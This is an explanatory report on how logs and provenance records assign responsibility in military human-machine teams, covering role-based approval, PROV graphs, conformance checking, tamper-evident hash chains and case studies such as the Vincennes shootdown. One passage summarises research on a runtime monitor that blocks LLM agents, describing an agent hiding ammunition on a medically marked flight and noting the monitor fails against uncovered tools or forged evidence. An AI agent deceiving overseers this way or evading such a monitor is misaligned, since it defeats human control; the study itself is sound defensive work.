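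Two other faults affected the link between the tool and the rest of the system. The Authority Pathway at times failed to update during an engagement. The Narrative module, which briefs the operator, also gave details of an engagement that the Authority Pathway did not appear to have approved. Either the briefing was wrong or the approval record was incomplete, and an investigator with only those two records could not tell which. These faults show that the lock and the log both depend on modules receiving each other's messages and interpreting them the same way. They do not show that the idea is unsound, because the partners had connected complex modules from several countries in a short time for a demonstration.

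The system also had no way for an operator to acknowledge a message. Chat messages came in without an alert, and operators sometimes missed important information. Gaetjens and her co-authors conclude that it would be unreasonable to hold an operator accountable for ignoring a message if the log cannot show whether they saw it. An "acknowledge" button would help, although a busy operator may press it without reading the message.

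### COMPACT: checking plans against policies

The Authority Pathway checks whether people have completed the required steps, while COMPACT checks whether a plan or a flight breaks a policy, whoever ordered it. For the 2018 trial, COMPACT's policies covered keeping aircraft apart, keeping them out of restricted airspace and maintaining communications through relays, but its design allows for many more.

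Suppose an aircraft called Falcon-42 is heading for a zone that has just been closed. COMPACT projects its path, predicts a violation and sends an alert to the Plan Monitor. The Plan Monitor requests a new route, and the Task Manager turns the request into a task. If a working agreement allows the software to change routes, the aircraft changes course at once. Otherwise the task waits for the operator. When an aircraft is about to fly out of communications range, the same chain of programs sends another to act as a relay.

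Airspace rules suit this method because they are largely geometric, so a program can calculate whether a path enters a zone. But whether an attack's expected harm to civilians would be excessive is a matter of judgement, and the review notes that software can apply a law only if the law is clear enough to write as a rule. In the Authority Pathway, a human tasking authority therefore judges whether an engagement is lawful. According to the review, this leaves a clear path for responsibility. The record does show that path, but how much it proves depends on what the tasking authority saw. A person who receives a completed checklist and an automatic damage estimate is judging conclusions that other people and programs have already reached.

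The absence of an alert from COMPACT is also ambiguous. The plan may satisfy every relevant policy, or it may break one that nobody programmed, and the operator has no obvious way to tell which. A log entry of "no violation found" is useful only alongside a list of the policies that COMPACT was applying at the time.

### How PROV describes a decision

Allied IMPACT's Provenance module records how information changed and who or what was responsible. It uses PROV, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published in 2013. PROV represents history as a graph with three kinds of node:

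- An entity is a thing, such as a route, an alert or a completed checklist.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Calling a play is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a program.

Links between the nodes state, for example, that an activity generated an entity or that one entity derives from another. Two kinds of link matter most to an inquiry. An association connects an activity to an agent and may include the agent's role and the plan it followed, meaning a set of instructions. A delegation states that one agent acted on behalf of another, which keeps some responsibility for the result. It can be limited to a single activity. In PROV's notation, Haddad's approval becomes:

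```
wasAssociatedWith(approve-118, haddad, -,
                  [prov:role="tasking authority"])
```

The dash means that the entry specifies no plan. PROV only provides a standard way to state that Haddad held the role. It does not check whether the statement is true, so investigators still need the history of role assignments to confirm it.

In IMPACT, the US system at the core of the allied one, all the modules exchange messages through a central hub. The recorder selects the relevant messages from this traffic and converts them into PROV while the system is running, so engineers did not have to rewrite the other modules. It can capture the order to fly a route, but not events that send no message, such as the operator's glance at two rejected routes or a conversation across the room.

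Templates make such records more consistent. A template is a fragment of a graph with blanks. One for play calls would have blanks for the operator, the proposed solutions, the chosen mission and the time. When an operator calls a play, the program supplies only these values, because the template already contains the links and the roles. Modules that use the same template must describe the same kind of decision in the same way. A checker can also flag any approval where the tasking authority is still blank.

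### A play call and an airspace violation

IMPACT's developers drew a graph for an ordinary play call. The call is an activity at the centre of the graph, and it generates an entity, the mission. The mission derives from another entity, a set of solutions that the interface software produced. Separate links attribute the mission to two agents, the operator and the aircraft that flies it (Falcon-41).

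This graph attributes the mission to both a person and an aircraft. Attribution in PROV has no field for a role, so it does not show which agent chose the mission and which carried it out. The developers could fix this by associating the play call with the operator in the role of "play caller" and the flight with Falcon-41 in the role of "vehicle".

The graph for an airspace violation starts with the policy checker, an agent that represents COMPACT. When Falcon-42 heads towards a no-fly zone, the checker creates an entity that stands for the violation. The Plan Monitor, another software agent, then carries out a rerouting activity on behalf of the operator. A delegation link is the natural way to express that relationship in PROV.

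The delegation shows whom the software was acting for, but not why it was allowed to act. To record that, the association between the rerouting and the Plan Monitor needs to include the working agreement as its plan. The agreement is itself an entity, attributed to whoever set it. Once the graph contains these links, a query in SPARQL, a language for searching such graphs, can answer the question "who decided?":

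```
SELECT ?agent ?role ?principal ?rule ?author WHERE {
  :new-route prov:wasGeneratedBy ?act .
  ?act prov:qualifiedAssociation ?assoc .
  ?assoc prov:agent ?agent ; prov:hadRole ?role .
  OPTIONAL { ?agent prov:qualifiedDelegation ?del .
             ?del prov:agent ?principal ;
                  prov:hadActivity ?act . }
  OPTIONAL { ?assoc prov:hadPlan ?rule .
             ?rule prov:wasAttributedTo ?author . }
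}
```

The query starts from the new route and finds the activity that produced it. It then finds the agent that carried out the activity and the agent's role. The optional parts look for a principal, on whose behalf the agent acted, and for the rule it followed and the author of that rule. Run on the two examples, with invented roles and an invented agreement number, it would return:

| Starting point | Agent | Role | Acted for | Rule | Author of rule |
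|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-41's mission | Operator | Play caller | – | – | – |
| Falcon-42's new route | Plan Monitor | Rerouter | Operator | Working agreement 4 | Operator |

A person made the decision for Falcon-41 at the time, while software acted for Falcon-42 with permission the operator had given beforehand. If a commander had instead approved automatic rerouting when the system was designed, the last column would name the commander, even though the software would still be acting for the operator. Investigators need both names because the operator may have had no power to switch the function off.

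A blank in the table may mean that nobody delegated the decision or that the recorder missed the delegation. The query also treats every play call alike. IMPACT presents the solution it calculates to be best, and the operator may select another. If the operator accepts the default after two seconds, the graph is the same as if they had accepted it after a careful comparison, unless the recorder also stores the alternatives and the times.

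### Provenance during a mission: HAC-ER

Researchers in Britain had already used PROV in a team of people and machines. HAC-ER, a disaster-response prototype they presented in 2015, used machine learning to combine reports from the public and show where help was needed. People and software then planned drone flights and tasks for rescuers on the ground. A provenance tool tracked information through all these stages.

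Such a record is useful during a disaster response, before any inquiry begins. Suppose twelve messages report people trapped in a school, and a drone flight and a rescue team's route both depend on them. If the messages turn out to be about a different school, the coordinator can follow the graph's links forward to every task that relied on them and recall the team.

IMPACT's developers applied the same idea to a military case. An operator sends a vehicle to investigate a report of hostile forces, and the report proves false. The graph connects the report to the play, so the system can notify the operator that the vehicle is free. Investigators can follow the same links backward to find the source of the false report. Using the records during the mission also gives a team a practical reason to keep them accurate, since errors will disrupt the mission long before any inquiry begins.

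Allied IMPACT had a second recorder, DARRT, which the Australian researchers built for tests and training. It displayed and stored measures of performance, and let observers bookmark moments such as when an operator was struggling. Gaetjens and colleagues think DARRT and the Provenance module together might satisfy Australia's legal duties to record decisions, but only if the records contain the right information in a form that people can interpret. Allies would also have to agree on who may see records about one another's personnel.

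### The Australian review

Allied IMPACT was a proof of technology, not a system intended for deployment. The Australian review discusses a hypothetical fielded version, using 20 topics from an earlier defence guide to ethical AI. One person did the review in about eight weeks, with advice from the system's developers. The review's seven scenarios are thought experiments, so they show how responsibility could become unclear but not how often it does.

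In one scenario, software assigns an aircraft from the fictional country of Dragonia to an operator from its ally Aldova, but the aircraft must still obey Dragonia's rules of engagement. When the allied troops chase their enemies across a border, those rules forbid the aircraft to follow, and it is too late to send another. The operator must either break Dragonia's rules or leave the troops without cover. A role-based log would show a valid transfer and then this dilemma, but no decision that created it, because nobody considered the rules when the aircraft changed hands. Blycha and colleagues propose credentials that state what a system may do. These would at least have made Dragonia's limits visible at the transfer, but they would have helped only if someone had also foreseen the border crossing.

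In another scenario, an operator needs to get an aircraft to an urgent surveillance mission, and the fast route briefly crosses civilian airspace. COMPACT blocks this route, even though it is late at night and air traffic control has no objection. The operator cannot see which policy is responsible or reach the person in charge of COMPACT, so they authorise the slow route and the aircraft arrives too late. The log will correctly show that the operator authorised the slow route, but not that they wanted the fast one. A fair record would also have to include the blocked attempt and the policy that blocked it.

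The obvious remedy is an override, but the review raises the question of how to balance this flexibility against abuse. The answer probably depends on the rule. For an airspace rule, the operator could override the block and enter a reason, and the log would record who decided and which policy they set aside. For weapon release, the same arrangement would let the operator bypass the tasking authority, removing the separation of duty that the Authority Pathway is meant to enforce. If weapon release must have an override, someone other than the operator should hold it.

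The system can also limit choices without blocking any, because it offers a finite number of plays and designing a new one during a mission would probably take too long. An operator may select a poor play because nothing better is on the list. The review raises the question of whether such an operator is still accountable for the result. A log that stores only the selected play makes the selection look like a free choice, so the log should also store the list that the operator saw.

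Australian defence scientists were studying voice analysis and eye tracking as ways to measure an operator's mental workload, so that future software could take over tasks or hide details when the load was high. Such software would complicate the record of who decided what. The review describes two hypothetical operators in the same exercise. One is tired, so the software starts assigning vehicles by itself and shortens its notifications. It is not allowed to move vehicles that the operator assigned earlier, so its choices get steadily worse and several missions fail. The other operator is alert, approves every assignment and does much better.

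Both operators hold the same role, but the software left them with different decisions to make. A role-based log that assumes fixed permissions would attribute the software's assignments to the tired operator. To avoid this error, the log would have to record each change in the division of work and the measurement that triggered it. That measurement may also be wrong. In another of the review's scenarios, an eye-tracking system wrongly classifies an operator's involuntary eye movements as inattention.

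The review recommends that the defence department create a framework for deciding who is accountable, and describes two options. One would spread responsibility across all the people and machines that contributed to a decision. Designers and developers would then have a reason to consider ethical risks throughout their work, but a careless scheme could make them, instead of the operator, the moral crumple zone. The other would treat the operator as a commander, responsible for what the software does even when the operator takes no part in the decision. This fits the existing military hierarchy, but the operator would need suitable training and a rank that matched the responsibility, since the software would be doing the work of dozens of people.

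Spreading responsibility requires a graph that extends back to design choices, and even then PROV shows only who contributed, not how much each contribution mattered. The command model needs less history but assumes that the operator has a commander's powers. In Allied IMPACT, the operator has such power over working agreements, which the operator can change, but not over COMPACT's policies or functions that senior officers approved in advance. For automatic actions, a fairer rule would start with whoever granted the permission and could withdraw it. For Falcon-42's new route, that is the operator if the permission came from working agreement 4, and the commander if it came with the system.

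## Checking a log against a procedure: a worked example

Once investigators know who took each step and under what permission, they still have to check whether the steps followed the procedure. This is called conformance checking, and it involves looking for steps that someone missed, added, took out of order or took in the wrong role. Companies and hospitals run such checks on very large logs, but the drone team's seven-step procedure is short enough to check by hand. The software detects a vehicle, Sergeant Lind identifies it and requests an engagement, Captain Osei does the legal check, Major Haddad authorises the strike, Corporal Reyes releases the weapon, and Lind assesses the damage.

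### Replaying the log on a Petri net

A Petri net is a diagram of a process with two kinds of node. Transitions stand for steps, and places stand for the states between them. A place can hold tokens. A transition can fire only if every place leading into it holds a token. Firing removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place that follows. For a fixed sequence, a single token marks how far the team has got:

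```
start → [detect] → p1 → [identify] → p2 → [request] → p3
  → [legal check] → p4 → [authorise] → p5 → [release] → p6
  → [assess] → end
```

A token in p4 means that Osei has finished his check and that only an authorisation may come next.

Rozinat and van der Aalst, in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, introduced a way to score a log on such a net. Their software goes through the logged steps in order and fires the matching transitions. If a transition lacks a token, the software adds one, counts it as missing and carries on. When the log ends, any token outside the end place counts as remaining. The score, called fitness, is

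fitness = ½(1 − missing/consumed) + ½(1 − remaining/produced)

*A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (Berti and van der Aalst, 2020) counts the token that starts the replay as produced and the token removed from the end place as consumed. Replaying a seven-step log that follows the procedure exactly therefore produces eight tokens and consumes eight, and the log's fitness is 1.

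Suppose the log has no entry for "authorise". The counts below are running totals.

| Logged step | Takes token from | Puts token in | Consumed | Produced | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | start | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Detect | start | p1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify | p1 | p2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Request | p2 | p3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Legal check | p3 | p4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Release | p5, which is empty | p6 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
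| Assess | p6 | end | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| (finish) | end | – | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The token that Osei's check put in p4 is still there, so one token remains. The fitness is ½(1 − 1/7) + ½(1 − 1/7) = 6/7, or about 0.857. Three other faulty logs give these results:

| Fault | Consumed | Produced | Missing from | Remaining in | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No authorisation | 7 | 7 | p5 | p4 | 6/7 = 0.857 |
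| No assessment | 7 | 7 | end | p6 | 6/7 = 0.857 |
| Authorisation after release | 8 | 8 | p5 | p5 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| Vehicle operator authorises | 8 | 8 | – | – | 1.0 |

### What the scores leave out

Fitness measures how much of the log the net can reproduce and gives every step the same weight, so a strike that nobody authorised gets the same score as one after which Lind forgot to assess the damage. A strike that was authorised late scores slightly better than either, although Reyes again released the weapon without authority.

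Rozinat and van der Aalst point out that replay penalises a run of missing steps no more than a single missing step, because one added token is enough to bridge the gap. If the team went straight from detection to release, with no identification, request, legal check or authorisation, its log would still score 0.75.

Added tokens can also make later violations look legitimate, a problem that Berti and van der Aalst call token flooding. Haddad's authorisation after the release leaves an unused token in p5. If Reyes then fires a second weapon, that release uses the token and counts as correct. The log now has eight steps, one missing token and one remaining token, so its fitness rises from 7/8 to 8/9.

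Averaging over many cases further reduces a violation's effect on fitness. A log of 100 strikes with one unauthorised release has a fitness of about 0.999. The same problem appears in Rozinat and van der Aalst's own invented example, in which the procedure for insurance claims requires an expert's opinion on every high-value claim. In one of their logs, 51 of the 252 high-value claims were processed without that opinion, but the log's fitness was still 0.995.

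The positions of the tokens are more useful than the score. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes how analysts read a missing token as a violation at a particular point. In the drone team's logs, a token missing from p5 means Reyes released the weapon before anyone had authorised it. The authorisation never came if the remaining token is in p4, and came late if the token is in p5.

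Even the positions don't reveal the fourth fault. Suppose an administrator mistakenly gave the vehicle operator's role permission to authorise strikes, and Reyes used it. The log contains all seven steps in the right order, so the replay is perfect. Rozinat and van der Aalst use only the case and activity name from each entry, not who performed the activity. *Utilizing process mining in quality management* (Bakhtiari, 2025) likewise lists case, activity and time as the required columns in hospital logs and treats the person or role as an extra. A literature review, *Conformance checking* (2020), found 31 articles that dealt only with the flow of steps and six that also covered matters such as time, roles or costs.

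The simplest remedy is to include the role in the step's name, so that the net requires "authorise as tasking authority". Reyes's entry then matches no transition. But Rozinat and van der Aalst delete unmatched entries before replay, so his log would become identical to one with no authorisation and would score 0.857. An investigator who looked only at the replay would not learn that somebody had pressed the button.

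### Alignments and weighted costs

Alignments avoid some of these problems by pairing the log with the complete run of the procedure that resembles it most. Here is the late authorisation:

| Log | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Detect | Detect |
| Identify | Identify |
| Request | Request |
| Legal check | Legal check |
| – | Authorise |
| Release | Release |
| Authorise | – |
| Assess | Assess |

Each row is a move. The log and the procedure agree where both columns contain the same step. A gap on the left marks a required step missing from the log, and a gap on the right marks a logged step that the procedure does not allow at that point. By default, matching moves have a penalty of 0 and all others a penalty of 1, as in *Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (2020). The software looks for the alignment with the lowest total penalty. The late authorisation adds 2, while a missing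 authorisation and a missing assessment still add 1 each.

Deviations can, however, be weighted by how serious they are. *Data-Driven Guideline Adherence in Data Representation and Compliance Measurement*, a review of such measures, reports that some hospital studies already weight the steps of a treatment guideline by clinical significance. The army might give a missing authorisation a weight of 10 and a missing assessment a weight of 1, so that the two logs' scores reflect the difference in seriousness.

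Weights can have side effects, because the software chooses the explanation of a log with the lowest total weight, which need not be the true one. If a missing authorisation has a weight of 10 and every other deviation has a weight of 1, the alignment above totals 11. But the software can instead treat Reyes's release as a stray entry, match the authorisation, and assume that the proper release followed but was never logged. That totals only 2, and it makes the unauthorised strike look like a clerical error. To prevent this, the army also has to give a release at the wrong point a weight of 10, which brings both explanations to 11.

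Costs can also cover roles. *Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets* (2020) describes earlier work with a cost function that counts several kinds of deviation, including deviations in data and resources. If a step in the wrong role has a cost of 10, Reyes's authorisation has a cost of 10 instead of 0, and the alignment shows which step he took. Someone still has to choose these costs, and a commander who wants good figures has a reason to set them low.

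### Rules in temporal logic

A different approach drops the score and checks each requirement separately. Temporal logic is a language for statements about what must happen before, after or within a certain time of something else. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, use it to write down the duties of controllers and pilots. The drone team's rules for one engagement request could look like this:

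| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Order | ¬release W authorise |
| Deadline | G(release → F≤600 assess) |
| Validity | G(release → P≤900 authorise) |
| Role | G(authorise(x) → tasking_authority(x)) |
| Separation of duty | ¬(F request(x) ∧ F authorise(x)) |

The symbol ¬ means "not", and W means "until", though the awaited event may never occur. Together they mean that there is no release until an authorisation occurs, and no release at all if none ever does. G means "at every point in the log", F "now or at some later point", and P "now or at some earlier point". The subscripts are limits in seconds, and x stands for any person. So the deadline rule requires an assessment within ten minutes of each release.

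A log breaks the order rule if the authorisation is missing or late. A missing assessment breaks the deadline rule, and Reyes's authorisation breaks the role rule. Each result is a named violation, and ninety-nine correct strikes do not offset it.

If Lind switches roles to authorise his own request, every step is in order and in the correct role, so he breaks only the separation rule.

The two rules differ only slightly in wording, but the order rule permits a release six hours after the authorisation, when the truck may have gone and a school bus may have stopped in its place. The validity rule limits the gap to fifteen minutes. Neither rule prevents two releases on a single authorisation, so the team would need another rule requiring a new authorisation before each further release.

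### A test on air traffic control

Air traffic control suits these methods because controllers and pilots have defined roles and mostly use set phrases. Luvini and colleagues built a monitor that transcribes radio messages and uses a language model to turn each one into a formal statement, such as "the controller told this aircraft to descend". The monitor combines these statements with the aircraft's broadcast positions and checks the resulting log against rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

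The researchers tested the monitor on recordings of the busiest hour on each of three days in 2022 at Allegheny County Airport in Pennsylvania. Annotators who had not seen the monitor's output found 12 violations, mostly errors in readbacks, in which a pilot repeats an instruction to confirm it. The best version had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.79, which corresponds to detecting 11 of the 12 violations and raising three false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.85.

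When the researchers changed only the language model, the score fell as low as 0.36. The rules were the same each time, so the difference came from how well the models reconstructed what people had said. The monitor gave the expected verdict in all 1,495 artificial situations that the researchers derived from real recordings. This shows the program applies its formulas correctly, but not that they capture everything the rulebook requires. The twelve violations are too few for a precise estimate, and most were minor.

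The researchers then replayed two accidents. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. The collision-avoidance system on one of them, a Tupolev, commanded a climb at 21:34:56, while the crew was descending on the controller's instruction. Under ICAO rules, the system's command takes precedence over the controller's. Crews have five seconds to respond, so in the replay the monitor reported the violation at 21:35:01, which was 31 seconds before the collision.

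This human-machine team had two sources of orders. A role-based log would show the crew following a valid instruction from an authorised controller, and the deviation from procedure would appear only when the entries were checked against the precedence rule. The crew never told the controller about the climb command, so a monitor on the ground would have needed data from the cockpit to warn of the deviation in time.

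In 2006, Comair Flight 5191 took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. The monitor detects the wrong-runway takeoff 19 seconds before impact. It also raises an earlier alarm because the takeoff clearance did not name a runway. Controllers were not required to name one in 2006, so an inquiry that used today's rules would wrongly find that the controller had committed a violation. The researchers built the logs for both accidents from the official investigation reports, so the replays test the rules on facts that investigators had already established.

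### Checking afterwards and blocking at run time

The same rules can be applied after the event, during it or before an action takes effect. Each rule has a definite result after the event, because every deadline in the log has passed, but some results are still open during operations. For example, five minutes after a release with no assessment, Lind has not yet broken the ten-minute rule. Luvini's monitor would treat the duty as "not yet violated" until the time ran out.

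A system can go further and block an action before it can do harm, as the Authority Pathway does with weapon release. This works for rules about what must happen before the action. When Reyes presses "release", software can check whether an authorisation exists, how old it is, and who gave it in which role. Blocking cannot enforce rules about what must happen afterwards, such as the requirement that Lind assess the damage. The system can only remind him or alert his superior.

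In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that blocks rule-breaking actions by software agents planning military medical evacuations and supply missions. The monitor tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world and allows it only if it breaks no rule. For example, a helicopter may launch only if a clearance and a launch authorisation were each given within a set period beforehand.

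Many violations in these simulations consist of several steps that are each permissible. For example, an agent obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft and plans a route across the front line. It then adds ammunition to the load, mentioning it only in the free text of the cargo list, and sends the aircraft across. The monitor has to combine location, earlier events and the wording of the cargo list to stop the crossing. No attack succeeded when all three kinds of check were in place, and the researchers saw no false alarms. Removing any one kind let a substantial share of attacks succeed. The agent still reached a permitted outcome after about four in five refusals. These results come from simulations, and the researchers acknowledge that the protection fails if an agent has a tool that the monitor does not cover or if someone can forge the evidence.

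Blocking is riskier when the rules fit the situation less well, as in emergency medicine. *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* (Bruckelt, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) examines TraumaFlow, a program that prompts hospital teams to follow a guideline for severe injuries. In 30 real cases, an observer recorded 74 prompts about actions that the team had not yet taken or that conflicted with what it was doing. The team acted on 37% of them and neither followed nor discussed 47%. The other 16% were inappropriate, such as advice to immobilise the neck of a patient with no sign of a neck injury. If TraumaFlow had blocked treatment until the doctors complied, about one in six of these prompts would have delayed treatment unnecessarily.

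Blocking also changes what a good score means. If the software blocks early releases, every log will show the correct order, even if the crew tried to fire too soon. An inquiry into such a crew therefore needs a record of the refused attempts.

### Missing entries and wrong clocks

All these checks depend on the log being a true account of what happened. If Osei gives his legal opinion by radio and nobody enters it, the log looks the same as if the team had never asked him. Luvini and colleagues similarly note that if an authorisation is missing from a recording, the controller may never have given it or may have given it before the recording began.

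People working under pressure leave many gaps in their records. *The performance and assessment of hospital trauma teams*, an older review, reports that checks of written medical notes missed 80% of the resuscitation errors that reviewers saw on video. Software helps somewhat. In Bruckelt's study, doctors completed an average of 20.5 of 25 items with TraumaFlow, compared with 18.4 on the paper form for the same patients. Almost a fifth of the items were still incomplete with the software.

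An inaccurate clock can make a log show events in the wrong order. Haddad's terminal records her authorisation at 14:07:32, and the drone records the release at 14:07:50. If the terminal's clock is 30 seconds slow, she really authorised the strike at 14:08:02, twelve seconds after the release. In that case, the log scores 1.0 when it should score 0.875. Investigators therefore need to know how far off each clock might be, and they cannot determine the order of two events recorded closer together than that.

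Salehi, Khayami and colleagues (2025) studied 214 chemotherapy cases at an Iranian cancer centre in *An Integrated Predictive Impact–Enhanced Process Mining Framework for Strategic Oncology Workflow Optimization*. Some entries gave the time only to the minute, so the researchers filled in the rest of the timestamp with a fixed rule to keep the events in order. That may be acceptable in a study of average delays, but a check of the order of those events partly tests that rule.

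### Protecting the log with a hash chain

Someone may also change the log after a strike. A hash function turns any text into a short value, its hash. Changing even one character of the text changes the hash, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find another text with the same hash. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content together with the hash of the previous entry:

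hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

The values below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14:05:10, Osei, legal check | 91c2 | 5e07 |
| 5 | 14:08:02, Haddad, authorise | 5e07 | b83a |
| 6 | 14:08:40, Lind, assess | b83a | 20f4 |

Suppose an officer changes the time in entry 5 to 14:07:32, to place the authorisation before the release. The hash of entry 5 becomes, say, 77d1, which no longer matches the b83a stored in entry 6. The officer can then hide the mismatch by recalculating entry 6 and everything after it. Someone outside the unit, such as a military court, can detect this only if the system regularly sends them its latest hash. Without such a copy, the officer could also delete the last entries, and the rest of the chain would look intact.

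A chain can also show the order of entries when clocks are unreliable. If the drone's release entry includes the hash of Haddad's authorisation, the authorisation entry must have come first, even if the timestamps are wrong. But the chain protects false entries too. If Reyes falsely types "authorised by Haddad", the hash only shows that nobody has changed his entry since. Kekatos and colleagues therefore record events outside the agent they are monitoring, so that a compromised agent cannot falsify the record of what it did.

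Armed forces may not want to show a complete log to outsiders. *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (Rodríguez-Flores, García-Bañuelos and colleagues, 2026) presents a form of token replay for such cases. The owner of the log encrypts each step before sending it, and the owner of the procedure calculates the token counts without decrypting the steps. The paper tests the method only on an artificial log. In a military inquiry, the unit would hold the key and choose which log to submit, so the inspector would also have to check that log against hashes received earlier.

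### When the procedure is vague or wrong

A check also needs a precise procedure, and written rules often leave gaps. Luvini and colleagues found that the aviation rules they used set duties but only one deadline, five seconds to respond to a collision warning. They chose the 30-second limit for readbacks themselves, so a pilot who answers after 31 seconds breaks their rule but not necessarily ICAO's.

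Analysts sometimes avoid this difficulty by letting software derive the procedure from the log. *Monitoring Colorectal Cancer Screening at Scale* (Monteiro, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) used both a model based on guidelines and models derived from past cases. The data covered 1.18 million people invited to bowel cancer screening in northern Portugal and almost seven million events. Fitness against the derived models was close to 1.00 throughout. Yet only about 60% of the patients who entered follow-up after a positive test had a colonoscopy within a year, while European guidelines recommend more than 90%.

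Fitness was high because so many patients dropped out that the derived models included dropping out as a normal path. Some of the missing colonoscopies may have gone unrecorded or taken place after the year ended, but the model would also count a real failure as normal. If the drone team had skipped the legal check in half of its past strikes, a model derived from its log would show the check as optional, and every strike would fit the model.

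Using a procedure written by experts avoids this circularity, but the fitness score still needs careful interpretation. Salehi and colleagues report a fitness of 0.97 for a seven-step chemotherapy procedure, but only 27 of the 214 cases contained exactly those seven steps in order. Elsewhere they report that about 12% of cases deviated, which is hard to reconcile with that count. Anyone relying on the 0.97 would need to check the individual cases.

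### Why proportionality resists encoding

Some duties are impossible to write as a rule of this kind without changing their meaning. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A programmer might try

G(release → harm ≤ k × advantage)

Software can roughly estimate the harm from the weapon and the buildings nearby, but advantage has no unit. Destroying one truck may be worth little on a quiet day and a great deal an hour before an assault, and the log of a single engagement doesn't include the assault plan. The law doesn't set a value for k either. Lind's damage assessment can't settle whether the strike was proportionate, because the test is what Haddad could reasonably expect when she decided. The number of people killed, even if it is zero, therefore doesn't determine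 whether the strike was lawful.

An army can replace the test with a fixed limit, such as no more than four expected civilian deaths. Software can check that easily, but the limit is a different rule because it ignores what the strike would achieve. It would allow a strike on an empty truck that was expected to kill four civilians, and forbid one that was expected to kill five but would stop a massacre.

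Kekatos and colleagues face a similar problem with perfidy, the war crime of abusing a protected status to deceive an enemy. Whether the disguised ammunition flight amounts to perfidy depends on intent, which a monitor cannot establish. Their system therefore blocks the flight based on its marking, cargo and position, which it can check, and leaves people to decide whether the flight is perfidious. An equivalent rule for the drone team would require Osei to enter the expected harm, the expected advantage and his reasons before Haddad can authorise a strike. The rule would stop a strike that nobody had assessed, but it would not catch a bad assessment by Osei.

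## Two military shootdowns: what the recordings settled

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded the airliner's height and identification code throughout the flight, along with many of the operators' button presses. These recordings were accurate and contradicted the crew's reports. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft that they had mistaken for missiles. In the British case, the crew followed its rules and trusted a computer classification that was wrong.

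### The watch on the Vincennes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and his superiors' comments. Seven positions in the ship's combat information centre mattered most:

| Position | Task that morning |
|---|---|
| Captain (Will Rogers) | Decide whether to fire |
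| Tactical action officer | Run the fight against surface vessels |
| Air-warfare adviser, call sign "Golf Whiskey" | Direct the air picture, advise the captain and talk to headquarters by radio |
| Anti-air coordinator | Authorise the steps of a missile launch at a console |
| Information coordinator | Pass on the range, height and identity of aircraft |
| Identification supervisor | Query aircraft for their identification codes |
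| Missile supervisor | Assign guidance radars and launch missiles once authorised |

Standing orders allowed only the captain and the tactical action officer to release weapons. Rogers had rearranged the other air-defence jobs for the Gulf. He moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him as adviser. A less experienced officer, who had qualified only through on-the-job training, took over as anti-air coordinator. Fogarty concluded that the change left the coordinator working largely as a console operator, while the adviser had too many duties to assess the aircraft independently.

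The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by military and civilian aircraft. The flight was 27 minutes late. Standing instructions required operators to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so an operator gave the airliner that label as it crossed the coast.

| Time (UTC) | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded height (feet) | Event |
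|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the airliner over the runway |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Identification supervisor reports a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Adviser tells headquarters the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; headquarters agrees but wants a warning first |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 | Rogers holds his fire |
| 06:54:05 | Under 12 | Over 12,000 | Rogers turns the firing key |
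| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits |

At 06:51 one officer jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. Nobody else in the room disputed that the aircraft was an F-14.

### A climbing aircraft that the crew remembered as descending

The airliner climbed all the way from take-off until the missile hit it. Crew members remembered something else:

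| Range (nautical miles) | Recorded height (feet) | Height recalled (feet) | Who recalled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 | Operator who broadcast warnings |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 | Combat system coordinator |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 | Air controller |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 | Operator who broadcast warnings |

The operator in the first and last rows said of the 7,800-foot figure, "I haven't been able to get [it] out of my mind". The ship's report of the engagement gives the same figure and describes the aircraft as descending at 445 knots, though its recorded speed was about 385 knots.

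Investigators traced one man's memory of 7,800 feet to a real reading from 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling towards the sea. He apparently remembered it as coming earlier. Without the tapes, an inquiry would have had several witnesses and an official message that all agreed, and it would probably have believed them.

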